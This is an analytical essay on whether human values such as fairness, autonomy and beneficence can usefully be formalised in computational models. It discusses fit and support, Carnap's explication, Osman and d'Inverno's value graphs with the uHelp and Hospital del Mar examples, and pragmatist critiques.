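# Whether human values can be usefully formalised in computational models, and what the answer depends on

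## What it means to formalise a value, and when the result is useful

Values are the things people care about and try to bring about, such as fairness, privacy, honesty and safety. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, quote a similar definition from the design scholars Mary Flanagan and Helen Nissenbaum. Computer scientists have tried to write such values down in a form that a machine can apply. A formal model of a value is a mathematical definition, score, constraint or learned function that stands for the value. In work on fairness it is often a constraint on a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. For example, a bank's program may sort applicants into likely and unlikely repayers in any way, so long as it approves men and women at the same rate. People disagree about whether values can be usefully formalised,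 partly because the term "formal model" covers a variety of things.

### Three kinds of formal model

A written definition states in advance what counts as meeting the value, as a speed limit does. A measure is a number people use to tell how much of the value is present. A council, for example, counts the people hurt on its roads each year to see how safe the roads are. A learned function is fitted to people's judgements, without anyone writing out the standard. For example, a newspaper's moderators mark several thousand reader comments as civil or uncivil, and a program finds the patterns of wording that go with the marks, then scores new comments by itself. Developers of chatbots train reward models in much the same way, from people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

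*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) similarly distinguishes between rules, utility functions (which give each outcome a number, so that a system can trade one value off against another) and training data, and finds a weakness in each. Rules need an exhaustive list of conditions and a ranking for when values conflict. Utility functions handle conflicts better, but someone has to assign numbers to things that are hard to quantify. Training data have their own biases. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) states fairly confidently that researchers can extract categories of value from people's written arguments, but it repeats a warning that such methods can reproduce the cultural and social biases in the text.

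All three kinds face a gap between a value and what people can observe or compute. Social scientists call fairness and well-being constructs because people can't observe them directly and have to infer them from what they can observe. To operationalise a construct is to replace it with something observable or computable, and a proxy is a measurable quantity used in its place. The casualty count is a proxy for safety, but it can mislead, because a road so frightening that nobody dares to walk along it will have very few injured pedestrians. Fish and Stark agree with earlier critics that formal models always depend on proxies because they rely on numbers.

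### Fit and support

Fish and Stark propose two conditions as an initial criterion for modelling a value. The model must bear a reasonable relation to the value it schematises (called "fit" here), and people must use the model for a purpose that serves the same value (called "support" here).

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. Elliott and McKaughan, in *Nonepistemic Values and the Multiple Goals of Science* (2014), argued that people can legitimately judge a scientific representation both by its relation to the world and by how well it meets its users' needs. A metro map, for example, gets the distances wrong but is useful to passengers. Fish and Stark apply the idea to values and make it stricter, since Elliott and McKaughan allow for many kinds of needs. A fairness score that gets a bank through an audit meets the bank's needs, but it has support in Fish and Stark's sense only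 if the bank's use of it leads to fairer treatment.

A rule can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other, as a speed limit shows. If the value behind a limit of 30 kilometres an hour (a little under 20 miles an hour) on a town street is care for the safety of other people on the road, the limit is a poor account of that value. It allows a driver to do 29 past a school gate in fog but not 34 along an empty, well-lit street at four in the morning. The British government's guidance, *Speed limits*, warns that the limit is an absolute maximum and that driving at that speed is not safe in all conditions. *Effectiveness of 30 km/h speed limit* (Yannis and Michelaraki, 2024) distinguishes excessive speed, which is above the limit, from inappropriate speed, which is within the limit but too fast for the conditions. According to the road safety campaign THINK!, speed contributes to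 around one in four fatal collisions on British roads, a figure that includes drivers who kept within the limit.

A speed limit does track one risk that a careful driver attends to. Yannis and Michelaraki cite a 13% chance that a pedestrian dies when hit by a vehicle at 30 kilometres an hour, and a 40% chance at 50. But the limit leaves out other things the driver attends to, such as fog and children.

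Yet such limits, though crude, do appear to improve safety, preventing a fair number of injuries. *Review of City-Wide 30 km/h Speed Limit Benefits in Europe* (2024) covers 40 cities and reports average falls of 23% in crashes, 37% in deaths and 38% in injuries. These are before-and-after comparisons, some of them over only a few months, and the pandemic distorted traffic in 2020, so the true effect could well be smaller. Wales offers a better test, because it can be compared with its neighbours. In September 2023 it cut the default limit on residential and busy pedestrian streets from 30 to 20 mph. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) reports that collisions on Welsh roads with a 20 or 30 mph limit fell by 22.5% between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024. On the same class of road, they fell by 4.7% in England and rose slightly in Scotland.

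A model can fit a value well and still be put to harmful use. Suppose that a function, learned from thousands of people's judgements, predicts very accurately how much it would hurt a given person if a given fact about them came out. This would be an excellent model of one part of privacy. A hospital could use it to decide which entries in a patient's record to hide from most of the staff. A blackmailer could use it to decide which secret to threaten to reveal, and a better fit would make the threats more effective. The function is the same in both cases, so support is a property of a particular use of the model by particular people, not of the model alone.

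### Are both conditions needed, and how much fit is enough?

One could reply that only support matters. On this view, if the speed limit saves lives, it doesn't matter whether it is a good account of careful driving. Elliott and McKaughan give some reason to accept this, arguing from two case studies that practical considerations can override accuracy when people assess a representation for practical purposes.

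But a model of a value needs some fit with that value, or it is only something that happens to help. A steep tax on petrol would probably reduce deaths on the road too, but nobody would call it a model of careful driving. Fit also gives a reason to expect the help to continue. The speed limit works because speed affects harm, so it will probably work on the next street too, whereas a score that moved with safety for no known reason could stop doing so at any time. Fit also matters because people learn from models. Fish and Stark want everyone a model affects to be able to draw meaningful conclusions from it about both the value and the world. A new driver who concludes from the sign that 30 is safe is wrong, which is presumably why the official guidance carries its warning.

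An accurate model might help people understand a value, for instance by showing where they disagree about it, even if no decision depends on the result. Such a model can still provide support, because clarifying a value can serve it. A useful model therefore still needs both fit and support, although the speed limit example suggests that a lot of support can make up for little fit.

Fish and Stark set no threshold for how closely a model must fit a value, saying only that modellers should get "in the ballpark". In their example of a miss, a modeller wants democratic equality, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson understands as equal social standing, but simply applies a statistic that compares how some benefit falls between groups. They expect a simple and thoughtful model to serve a value better than a complicated one, so a reasonable fit doesn't require as much detail as possible.

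Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, offer a more usable standard, adequacy for purpose. The speed limit of 30 is adequate for deciding whom to fine, because police can apply it from the roadside and drivers know it in advance. It would be inadequate as the whole of a driving test. This standard seems right, but if the purpose determines how much fit is enough, then whoever chooses the purpose also decides how much fit is required, and the two conditions are less independent than they look.

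### Why the conditions are hard to assess

Judging how well a model fits a value requires comparing the two, but there is no agreed reading of a value such as fairness to compare the model with. Even specialists do not share one idea of what a value is. Elliott and Korf, in *Values in Science* (2024), find that much of the philosophical literature on science and values has discussed different concepts of value without making the differences clear. In machine learning, 79% of the papers examined in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), all of which ostensibly set out to align models with values, neither define nor describe the term. Social scientists can test construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture, but those tests also need some prior idea of the construct.

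Fish and Stark point out that a designer could exploit this vagueness to claim that any system upholds fairness, by redefining fairness as whatever the system does. Suppose a lender's program turns down nearly everyone from one district. The lender could say that fairness means judging all applicants by the same formula, which the program does, and a critic would find no mistake in the mathematics. Fish and Stark's remedy is for the team to commit to a specific goal, such as a stated kind of equality, before it builds anything, so that it can later test the system against that goal. This should stop a team from changing its definition afterwards, but it does less about a team that picks a convenient definition at the start.

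Support has a different problem, because it takes time to establish. Fish and Stark describe a double bind in which designers should not build a system without considering its consequences, but can hardly know the consequences until they build it. Wales is in this position even with something as simple as a speed limit. Senedd Research reports that Transport for Wales wants at least three years of collision data before it judges the policy, and the final evaluation will come out in 2029, about six years after the change. Meanwhile, the Welsh Government counted 1,469 collisions on roads with 20 and 30 mile-an-hour limits in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2022 but 2% more than in 2024.

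Checking support also requires a measure, and the measure can change. Two of the four Welsh police forces now use a fixed list of injuries, rather than officers' judgement, to decide how serious an injury is. This change tends to raise the number they record as serious. The recorded number of people killed or seriously injured on all Welsh roads was 19% higher in 2025 than in 2022, and the Welsh Government cannot say whether the increase is genuine or comes from the new method. The question about support has become a question about fit, namely whether the casualty figures match actual harm. Checking a hiring program that is supposed to be fair would be harder, because people broadly agree on what a road injury is but would first have to settle what counts as harm in hiring.

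### The positions, and what divides them

Some researchers, including Abebe and colleagues, find formal definitions useful because precision can expose choices hidden by a vague word and give people something definite to contest. JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves hold that a value is a hypothesis about a situation, which people test by acting on it, and that nobody can first identify the value and then apply it like a formula. Their view fits an emphasis on practice, meaning a shared, learned activity, such as nursing or judging, in which people show what a value requires by how they act and correct one another. Other researchers would have a model learn values from people's judgements and choices instead of defining them. Green and Viljoen object that formal methods can account only for what their own language can express, so adding social values to a model may sometimes be useful but is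 never a full remedy.

Some positions fall in between. Fish and Stark accept much of the criticism but think that modellers who design carefully, guided by four "reflexive values", can produce models worth having. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) favours "thick models of value", which give values some formal structure and can connect each value to human situations and practices.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether anyone can check how well a model fits a value without an agreed reading of that value. If nobody can, a definition's precision doesn't show that it is correct, and a learned function has the same problem. The second is what it shows when two reasonable definitions of the same value conflict. It might show that the word covers several values, that people have a real choice to make between the definitions, or that a definition was the wrong tool. The third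 is whether using a model serves the value or gradually changes it, as would happen if drivers came to believe that careful driving required only keeping under 30.

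## The case for defining values precisely

### Carnap's method and Strawson's complaint

Philosophers were replacing vague concepts with exact ones, and arguing about the practice, long before anyone tried to program fairness. Rudolf Carnap called the method explication and set it out in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). To explicate a concept is to replace an inexact one from everyday or early scientific use with a new, exact one. In a passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, Carnap says that although the old concept can't be stated exactly, one should first make it as clear as possible with informal explanations and examples.

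Temperature is a standard example of the benefits of precise definition. The same bath can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other, but a thermometer gives one reading, and physicists can state laws about temperature that they could not have stated about felt warmth.

Carnap judged a replacement for a concept by four standards. It should be similar enough to the old concept to be used in its place in most cases. It should be exact, with definite rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant above all being useful for stating general laws or theorems. And it should be simple, although simplicity matters only when candidates do equally well on the other three standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity ensures that the new concept addresses the relevant subject, and the other three standards ensure that replacing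 the old concept is worthwhile.

Carnap's criterion of similarity is close to fit. His criterion of fruitfulness is further from support, because a definition of fairness that led to elegant theorems would be fruitful in his sense even if every bank that used it treated its customers worse. Brun (2015) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, and distinguishes this from re-engineering them for other purposes. A bank wants a definition of fairness for a practical purpose, so it can use Carnap's method but also needs to test the definition for support.

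P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept with an exact one, known as explication, does not answer the question people had about the original. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says he wishes he understood the human heart. The same objection applies to formalising values. A woman who wonders whether she has been fair to her brother over the care of their mother will get little help from a ratio of hospital visits. The usual summary is that explication changes the subject, but Pinder, in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, calls this summary unfair to Strawson and thinks his real argument survives the replies to it.

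Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool. Maher (2007) defends Carnap's side in *Explication Defended* but finds this reply inadequate. It does seem to miss the point, because it shows that an exact concept can be useful, which Strawson could grant, but not that it answers the original question. This hardly matters with temperature, since people don't object when a physicist stops talking about warmth. It matters more with fairness, because an organisation that substitutes its own exact concept usually still calls it fairness.

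A better answer is available when an organisation has to act. A housing office with one empty flat and two hundred applicants will choose someone whether or not it has defined need. Without a written standard it will use an unwritten one, which may vary with the official and the time of day. The office must then choose between an exact standard that captures need imperfectly and a vague one that nobody can inspect. This argument doesn't apply to the woman and her brother, who have no such decision to make. The argument for precision is therefore strongest where somebody has to decide many cases by one rule.

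### What precision offers the people affected

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues make the political version of this case in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They accept the criticism that much technical work on fairness treats an unjust status quo as fixed, and they don't claim that computing can solve social problems on its own. But they argue that it can help people who want fundamental change in four ways. It can measure a problem, show the limits of technical solutions, and draw new public attention to an old problem. It can also act as a "formalizer", because a computer needs an explicit definition of the problem, and writing one can change how people understand the problem and the possible responses to it.

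Suppose a housing office has promised its flats to those in greatest need, and now wants a program to rank the applicants. Someone has to decide whether a family in a damp flat comes before a man who sleeps in his car, and how many points applicants should get for each year on the waiting list. The office was already making these choices, but the phrase "greatest need" hid them. A tenants' group can hardly challenge that phrase, since everyone agrees with it, but it can campaign against giving ten points for each year of waiting and calculate who would have got a flat if the figure had been five.

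The benefit depends on the tenants being able to see the formula, understand it and get it changed, so precision helps most where people already have some power to object. A secret formula, or a published one that only engineers can read, gives them little more to contest than the old phrase did, and it may look more authoritative. Vagueness can also be useful, because councillors who would never agree on a points table may well agree to house those in greatest need, and some people get housed as a result.

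### A value as a graph

Most researchers who put values into software have represented them as bare labels or as goals. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024, revised February 2026), Osman and d'Inverno offer what they believe is the first formal model of values that also covers their meaning, relative importance and relations to one another. They draw on social psychology, especially Shalom Schwartz's work on how people rank values as guiding principles in their lives.

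One formal model represents a value as a taxonomy, V = (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of arrows between them, and I is a function that gives each node an importance or leaves its importance undefined. Each arrow runs from a more general concept to a more specific one, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. A node can have more than one parent, so "equal treatment" can sit under both "equality" and "social justice".

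The graph has two kinds of node. A label node contains only a word, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A property node contains a condition that a computer can check, such as that a person has offered help more often than she has asked for it. Property nodes appear only at the bottom of the graph, because a checkable condition should not be more general than the idea it makes concrete. A condition can describe an outcome or set a rule about actions, such as a ban on lying.

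A machine can check behaviour using only the property nodes. Osman and d'Inverno keep the labels so that people can compare several readings of fairness and argue about which to adopt. This partly answers Strawson's complaint. Carnap replaces the vague concept with an exact one, whereas Osman and d'Inverno keep the vague word at the top of the graph, and anyone can add another reading under it if the existing ones miss something.

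The model also allows different people to hold different graphs. Osman and d'Inverno deny that there is a universal taxonomy of fairness, and leave open how a group should settle on a common one. An elected board might decide in a hospital, for example, while members might vote in an online community. But they say that engineers must define the properties, while the people concerned discuss the labels. If so, engineers make most of the choices that Abebe and colleagues want to bring into the open.

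### Fairness in a mutual-aid app

Osman and d'Inverno take their main example from uHelp, an app that Osman and others developed at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona. Its users ask people in their social network for everyday help, such as standing in for them at work or lending chairs for a party. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), a longer account of the model, Osman and d'Inverno report discussing the app with an association of single-parent families in Barcelona. These parents understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who constantly asked for help and never offered any.

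Balanced give and take can still be defined exactly in at least two ways. A member's requests can be compared either with the number of times she offered to help or with the number of times somebody chose her to help. A member who has made 6 requests and 8 offers, and has been chosen 3 times, is fair by the first definition because she has asked for less than she offered (6/8 = 0.75), but unfair by the second because she has asked for twice what she gave (6/3 = 2). Both definitions are reasonable, and the choice between them decides whether an app that enforces the rule would let her ask again. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that begins by counting help given, finds that the app is blocking willing members whom nobody picks, and adds the definition that counts offers.

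The printed formulas, however, give the opposite results. They define each property as a ratio of requests to help that is greater than 1. By that test the member fails when offers count as help, since 0.75 is below 1, and passes when only help given counts. This is probably a mistake, because the prose of both papers describes fairness as not asking for more help than one volunteers. The score for how well a member satisfies the property also rises with this ratio, so the member who asks for the most help and offers the least scores best. The February 2026 version still contains these formulas.

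The slip shows that a formal definition can be exact and still get the value backwards, and a program would apply it anyway. But anyone can find the mistake by working through an example with three numbers. A mistake in an official's private sense of who is greedy would be much harder to find. The mathematics is correct, so the error shows only when a reader compares the formula with the ordinary idea of give and take. Applying Carnap's similarity standard therefore still requires people who understand the old concept.

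The researchers later discussed uHelp with a community whose volunteers support older people. This group understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Balanced give and take was wrong for them because the older members were there to receive help and should feel free to ask for it without volunteering. JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves might describe this as people revising a hypothesis about their situation. In Osman and d'Inverno's model, the engineers add a branch to the graph and the community sets the importance of the old properties to 0.

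The new property requires the difference between the actual distribution of tasks and an even one to be smaller than some threshold. Osman and d'Inverno suggest standard measures of that difference, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose four volunteers do 4, 3, 2 and 1 of ten tasks. The divergence from an even split is about 0.11, so the division is fair if the threshold is 0.2 and unfair if it is 0.1. Whoever chooses the threshold is judging how much unevenness volunteers should put up with, even though it looks like a technical setting.

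### Should importance be an average?

Osman and d'Inverno require the importance of a general concept to be an aggregate of the importance of the concepts directly below it, a property they call coherence. In their examples, importance runs from −1, for a value someone opposes, through 0, for indifference, to 1.

They place three requirements on the function that does the aggregating:

- Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference.
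- Idempotence: if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- Monotonicity: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Idempotence and monotonicity keep the result between the smallest and the largest of the children's numbers. Replacing every number with the smallest one can't raise the result, because of monotonicity, and makes it equal to that smallest number, because of idempotence. The original result was therefore at least that large. The same argument with the largest number gives the upper limit. Osman and d'Inverno add symmetry to these two properties and conclude that the function must be an averaging operator. They use the ordinary average in their examples.

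With the ordinary average, a value can lose importance because somebody adds a reading of it that the community doesn't care about. Suppose fairness has a single reading, balanced give and take, with importance 0.8, so fairness also has importance 0.8. If somebody adds a second reading, about fair rewards, which the community rates at 0, the importance of fairness drops to 0.4, although nobody in the community cares any less about anything.

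The drop may be defensible. If fairness covers two things, a community that cares about only one of them perhaps does care less about fairness in general than a community that cares about both. But the number also depends on how finely someone has divided the graph. If an engineer splits give and take into two readings, one for errands and one for childcare, each with importance 0.8, the average rises by a third, from 0.4 to 0.53, although the community's values haven't changed. The number also matters in practice, because the algorithm in the longer paper reports an error and stops if a member rates fairness itself at 0.8 and its two readings at 0.8 and 0.

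Osman and d'Inverno could answer that 0 means the reading is absent. They say that a community removes a node by setting its importance to 0, and they hide such nodes when they draw the graph. In their text on the volunteers for older people, the even division of work has importance 0.9, the other properties have 0, and fairness gets 0.9. But their printed algorithm averages the importances before hiding any nodes, so it would give fairness 0.45.

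Leaving out the zeros before averaging would fix this case but violate monotonicity in another. If the community came to care very slightly about fair rewards, at 0.01, that reading would be included in the average again, and the importance of fairness would fall from 0.8 to about 0.4, even though the community cared more about one kind of fairness than before.

| Rule for the parent | Readings of 0.8 and 0 | Readings of 0.8 and 0.01 |
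|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.4 | 0.405 |
| Average without the zeros | 0.8 | 0.405 |
| Largest reading | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A better answer is to give up the ordinary average, which Osman and d'Inverno present only as one possible choice. Taking the largest number also meets their three requirements, and if no importance is negative, it is the only rule that meets them and also ignores readings of importance 0. Such a rule must give 0.8 for readings of 0.8 and 0. If the second reading rises to anything up to 0.8, the result can't fall, by monotonicity, and it can't exceed the largest reading, so it stays at 0.8.

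Under this rule, fairness matters to a community as much as the reading of fairness it cares about most. This seems sensible, but the rule handles opposition badly. If people rate one reading at 0.8 and detest another at −1, the rule gives 0.8, which leaves out their opposition. The ordinary average is −0.1, which makes them look almost indifferent. A single number for fairness is probably not much use in such a community, and its members would do better to look at the separate readings.

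This is a fairly good argument for formal definition. Because Osman and d'Inverno stated their requirements, a critic can work out what follows from them, find a case where the result looks wrong and see which choice to change. The critic would have found it harder to fault an essay that only called for coherence among a person's values.

### Scoring behaviour and rules

Osman and d'Inverno calculate how well someone's behaviour aligns with a value directly from the property nodes. They multiply the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, add up the products and divide by the number of properties. In their example, a mutual-aid community satisfies the give-and-take property to degree 0.5 and the division-of-work property to degree 0.9. The properties have importances of 1 and 0.5 respectively, so the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)/2 = 0.475.

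Zeros cause a problem here too. The graph behind this example has a third property, the count of help given, whose importance is 0. Osman and d'Inverno leave it out. If they had included it, they would have divided by 3, and the same community with the same concerns would have scored about 0.32. Even without it, a community that satisfied the other two properties perfectly would score only 0.75. Dividing by the total importance instead of the number of properties would fix both problems. The example would score 0.63, perfect behaviour would score 1, and a property of importance 0 would make no difference.

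A score of this kind also turns prohibitions into weights. Suppose one of the most important properties, weighted as highly as possible, is that a member never lies about her availability. A member who lies but does perfectly on three other equally important properties still scores 0.75. Anyone who thinks some conduct is never acceptable would have to check for it separately before calculating the average.

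Sierra, Osman and colleagues had earlier worked out a way to score rules instead of people, in *Value alignment: a formal approach* (2021). They treat a value as preferences between states of the world, and a rule aligns with the value to the extent that it moves the world towards preferred states. Suppose a proposed uHelp rule would block requests from anyone who has asked for more help than she has offered. A modeller would work out what could happen under the rule and how much each step would change the community's fairness. If three equally likely steps change fairness by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.2, the average gain is 0.1, which the modeller can compare with the figure for a gentler rule, such as a reminder. This comes closer to support than a score for behaviour does, because it concerns what happens when people use a rule. But both the consequences and the measure of fairness come from the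 modeller's own picture of the community.

### The hospital collaboration

The most demanding trial of this approach is at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, where Osman and her colleagues are trying to define the four principles that dominate medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (not harming the patient), autonomy and justice. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) describes several months of intensive discussion with three of the hospital's doctors in 2023 and 2024.

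The researchers say that the discussions produced clear equations for beneficence and non-maleficence, but what they published is closer to a template. It compares a patient's condition before and after treatment on a list of criteria, such as frailty, pain and ability to live independently, and adds up the changes. If pain falls from 3 to 1 and frailty rises from 2 to 3, for instance, the simplest version gives a net benefit of 1. The central question about beneficence is whether a two-point fall in pain should outweigh a one-point rise in frailty. The researchers found this too slow to settle by discussion, and they worried that any answer would represent only three doctors.

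They arrived at three rules for autonomy. Staff must inform the patient about the treatment unless the patient prefers not to know, they must respect the patient's wishes, and nobody may pressure the patient. Their variables for measuring autonomy cover the patient's understanding, the information given and freedom from pressure, but not whether staff did what the patient wanted. On those three variables alone, a doctor could fully inform a patient, apply no pressure, hear a clear refusal, operate anyway and still receive the highest score for autonomy. The omission may be an oversight, and readers can again find it because the variables are listed.

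They found no rules for justice, partly because nobody can judge it from one patient's record, since it depends on how the hospital treats similar patients. Yet Osman and d'Inverno report that all three doctors who discussed how to rank the four principles put justice first, at least for their own hospital.

The researchers therefore designed a study to derive definitions from people's judgements. Ten doctors and nurses would judge 150 realistic invented cases and say whether a given action promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle. A program would then search for the arithmetic formula that best matched their answers, with a penalty for complicated formulas. Matching the answers and penalising complexity are close to Carnap's criteria of similarity and simplicity. The paper gives no results.

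A short follow-up, *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025), describes an algorithm that would use such judgements to recommend treatments. Rather than ranking the four principles, it offers every action that no alternative beats on one principle without doing worse on another, and lets the user choose. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues claim that the resulting protocol aligns with all four principles by construction. That claim is too strong, because an operation the patient has refused stays on the list if no other option would do her as much good. They leave a trial on the hospital's own protocols to future work.

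*Medical Protocols*, a page from VALAWAI, the European research project behind the work, describes a tool with a modest purpose, which is to give staff feedback on actions they are considering. It would work alongside a system the hospital already uses to help patients and staff decide together how intensively to treat. Sierra (2026), in *Máquinas que saben lo que importa*, goes further and lists clinical decision support among the practical applications that demonstrate the approach's viability. The 2024 and 2025 papers on the hospital contain designs for such a tool but no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

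## The case that values cannot be separated from practice

The researchers at the Hospital del Mar asked doctors what beneficence means so that a program could later apply the answer. Pragmatists, who follow the American philosopher John Dewey, would object to defining the value before applying it, because people find out what a value requires partly by acting on it. John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules could contain everything a good person knows about how to act. If he is right, the researchers could not get a complete set of rules from the doctors, however long they interviewed them.

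People can draw three conclusions of very different strength from these arguments. The weakest is that no finite set of rules states everything a value requires, which philosophers call uncodifiability. The second, which is stronger, is that the acts a value requires share no pattern that anyone could describe without using the language of values. The third, which would matter most to the hospital, is that even a partial model of a value is useless. Most drivers accept something like the first conclusion and reject the third, because they obey speed limits without thinking that the limits cover everything careful driving requires.

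### Values as hypotheses

Dewey wrote more about valuation, which is an activity, than about values as things people have. De Munck, writing on Dewey and the economist Amartya Sen, explains that Dewey distinguished prizing something from appraising it. A couple prize life in the country when they hold it dear, and begin to appraise it when they work out what living there would involve, such as an hour's drive to work and a teenage son with no bus to his friends. In appraising, people consider means and ends together in one situation, so they can change the end too. The couple may decide that all they really wanted was a garden. Welchman, in *Logic and Judgments of Practice*, follows Dewey's account of value judgements through works from 1902 to 1929.

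JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015), in *Values as hypotheses*, apply Dewey's ideas to design. Researchers largely agree that design is not neutral but, as JafariNaimi and colleagues point out, disagree about how values get into a product. Some look to its effects, some to its makers' intentions and others to its users' preferences. Even so, the usual advice to designers is to understand the relevant values better and then apply them. In a summary of the project, also called *Values as Hypotheses*, JafariNaimi objects that this advice misses what values do while people are acting. She and her colleagues treat a value as a tentative guide that designers confirm or revise by acting on it. The designer therefore asks which situation needs action and what action it needs.

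*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes a version of the two-step method called a values hierarchy. Designers expand each value into norms, which are properties the technology should have, and then turn each norm into a requirement that engineers can build. For example, privacy might become the norm that only staff treating a patient can open her record, and that norm might become a check at login. Pragmatists warn that designers may work only from values to requirements, and never learn from the login check that they had misunderstood privacy.

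This criticism is somewhat unfair to the methods. The hierarchy is meant to record how the people concerned interpret a value in a particular setting. *About VSD*, which describes an older method called value sensitive design, asks designers to account for values throughout the design process, not only at the start. A team that revised its hierarchy after every trial would be doing much of what JafariNaimi and colleagues want.

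JafariNaimi later applied the idea to self-driving cars. Supporters of these cars often admit that some crashes will still be fatal and that a "moral algorithm" would decide who dies, but they accept this because there would be fewer crashes. *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (JafariNaimi, 2017) argues against programming cars in this way. An engineer following the two steps would settle how much each life counts and then program the answer. In *Smart Cars/Moral Algorithms*, JafariNaimi suggests that genuine concern for the people who die on the roads should instead lead to a rethinking of transport, including how cities are designed and why some groups are more at risk. The problem might then be a wide road between a housing estate and a school, which a better algorithm would not change.

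This is a good reason not to treat the crash as representative of the whole problem. But a manufacturer still has to make a choice, as the housing office does with one empty flat. It has to decide how hard a car brakes when its sensors detect something that could be a child or a plastic bag.

The comparison with hypotheses also gives some support to formal definitions. A hypothesis is worth testing only if it is definite enough to fail, and a formal definition is very definite. The members of Osman and d'Inverno's imagined community could see why their first definition of fairness had failed because they knew exactly what the app was counting. The pragmatist argument is therefore an objection only to definitions that nobody revises. Fish and Stark themselves take up the idea of values as hypotheses.

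Pragmatists also need to say what counts as passing the test. A firm may think its hiring rule works well because complaints have stopped, when they stopped because rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected. Somebody has to decide whose experience counts, and that is a question about fairness. Testing a value by acting on it therefore requires some prior understanding of the value, just as testing a measure of it does.

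### Treating values as things

Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, make a related criticism of a movement that tries to bring society's values into new technology from the start. One of the movement's leading approaches takes values such as safety and privacy from European treaties. Another asks the people concerned to deliberate about their values, but with little explanation of how they would know what these are. Boenink and Kudina think both approaches risk an "entity trap", in which values are treated as finished things that only need to be collected. They partly blame language, since nouns such as "autonomy" and "privacy" sound like the names of objects. Following Dewey, they regard values as products of experience as well as guides to it.

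The main example for this view is respect for a patient's autonomy. Most doctors now aim for it, and many countries require it by law. But a doctor still has to work out how to respect the autonomy of a Mr Smith who has come in with a minor complaint for the third week running, or of a patient whose choice of treatments an insurer's new computer system has severely limited. The word "autonomy" sums up what people learned from many earlier cases, so it gives the doctor a place to start, but it doesn't determine what she should do about Mr Smith.

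Treating values as fixed hides this work of interpretation. Boenink and Kudina add that it also narrows the ways of resolving a conflict. Suppose a hospital wants cameras on a ward for safety, and patients object on grounds of privacy. If both values have fixed meanings, the hospital can only rank one above the other or trade some of one for more of the other. But staff who treat the meanings as open may discover that patients mind strangers watching them but don't mind a sensor that detects falls.

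People also value things without reflecting on them. In another of Boenink and Kudina's examples, somebody who drives to work every day is continuing a habit, which may have begun because there was no bus, rather than deciding each morning that comfort matters more than sustainability. She might well say on a questionnaire that she cares about sustainability. Boenink and Kudina therefore put little trust in surveys of values, and recommend studying what people do, what problem a routine first solved and whether it still suits the situation.

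An interview study of designers gives their view some support. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024) uses discursive psychology, which examines what people do by talking, without assuming that their words report what is in their minds. When interviewers asked designers how values influenced their work, many justified their values by explaining where these had come from, but had difficulty describing how the values affected their decisions. The study suggests that such answers may partly be a way for people to manage how they appear to others. If so, a team that collects values by interview will get some answers shaped by the wish to look good.

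These findings suggest that interviews are a poor first step for a method that has to know the values before it can apply them. The designers' values may still have had an influence, since people can often do things they can't explain, such as keeping a bicycle upright.

*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) studies designers at work. Several began with clearly stated values, used an AI system to generate ideas, and then rejected ideas that felt wrong, incomplete or potentially harmful. The study concludes that values served less as fixed principles than as changing commitments, which the designers clarified by noticing when something conflicted with them.

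This fits Dewey's account, but the designers may instead have known all along what they cared about and only found the words for it when they saw a bad example. One participant, designing for sustainability, couldn't tell whether the AI's implicit values were influencing the design in ways that conflicted with the participant's own. If even the person concerned can't tell, an outside observer will find it hard to judge whether a value has changed or become clearer.

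### What a kind person knows

McDowell uses kindness as an example of this sort of knowledge, which people have but can't fully state. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and does so for that reason, not from blind habit or for the sake of a good reputation. McDowell compares this ability to perception. The kind person sees what the situation requires without needing the concept of kindness, and may simply think of what she does as "the thing to do". On this view, designers who can't explain how their values guide them may still have those values.

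McDowell distinguishes kindness from being gentle with people's feelings. A teacher who raises a boy's mark because he is crying spares his feelings but is unfair to the rest of the class. If a virtue produces only right conduct, as McDowell supposes, then a truly kind teacher must also recognise when fairness matters more. Nobody can then have one virtue completely without having all of them. A complete model of kindness would therefore also have to cover fairness, honesty and any other virtue that could bear on the same decision.

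This step works only if a virtue never leads anyone to act wrongly, which is open to doubt. Many people would say that the teacher was kind but unfair. If they are right, a modeller can define kindness and fairness separately and then weigh them, as Osman and d'Inverno do.

McDowell also doubts that good people weigh their reasons in this way. He thinks that for a courageous person who stays to help, the danger is no reason to run at all, rather than a reason outweighed by a better one. A program could imitate this by setting the weight of danger to zero in certain circumstances, but somebody would have to list them.

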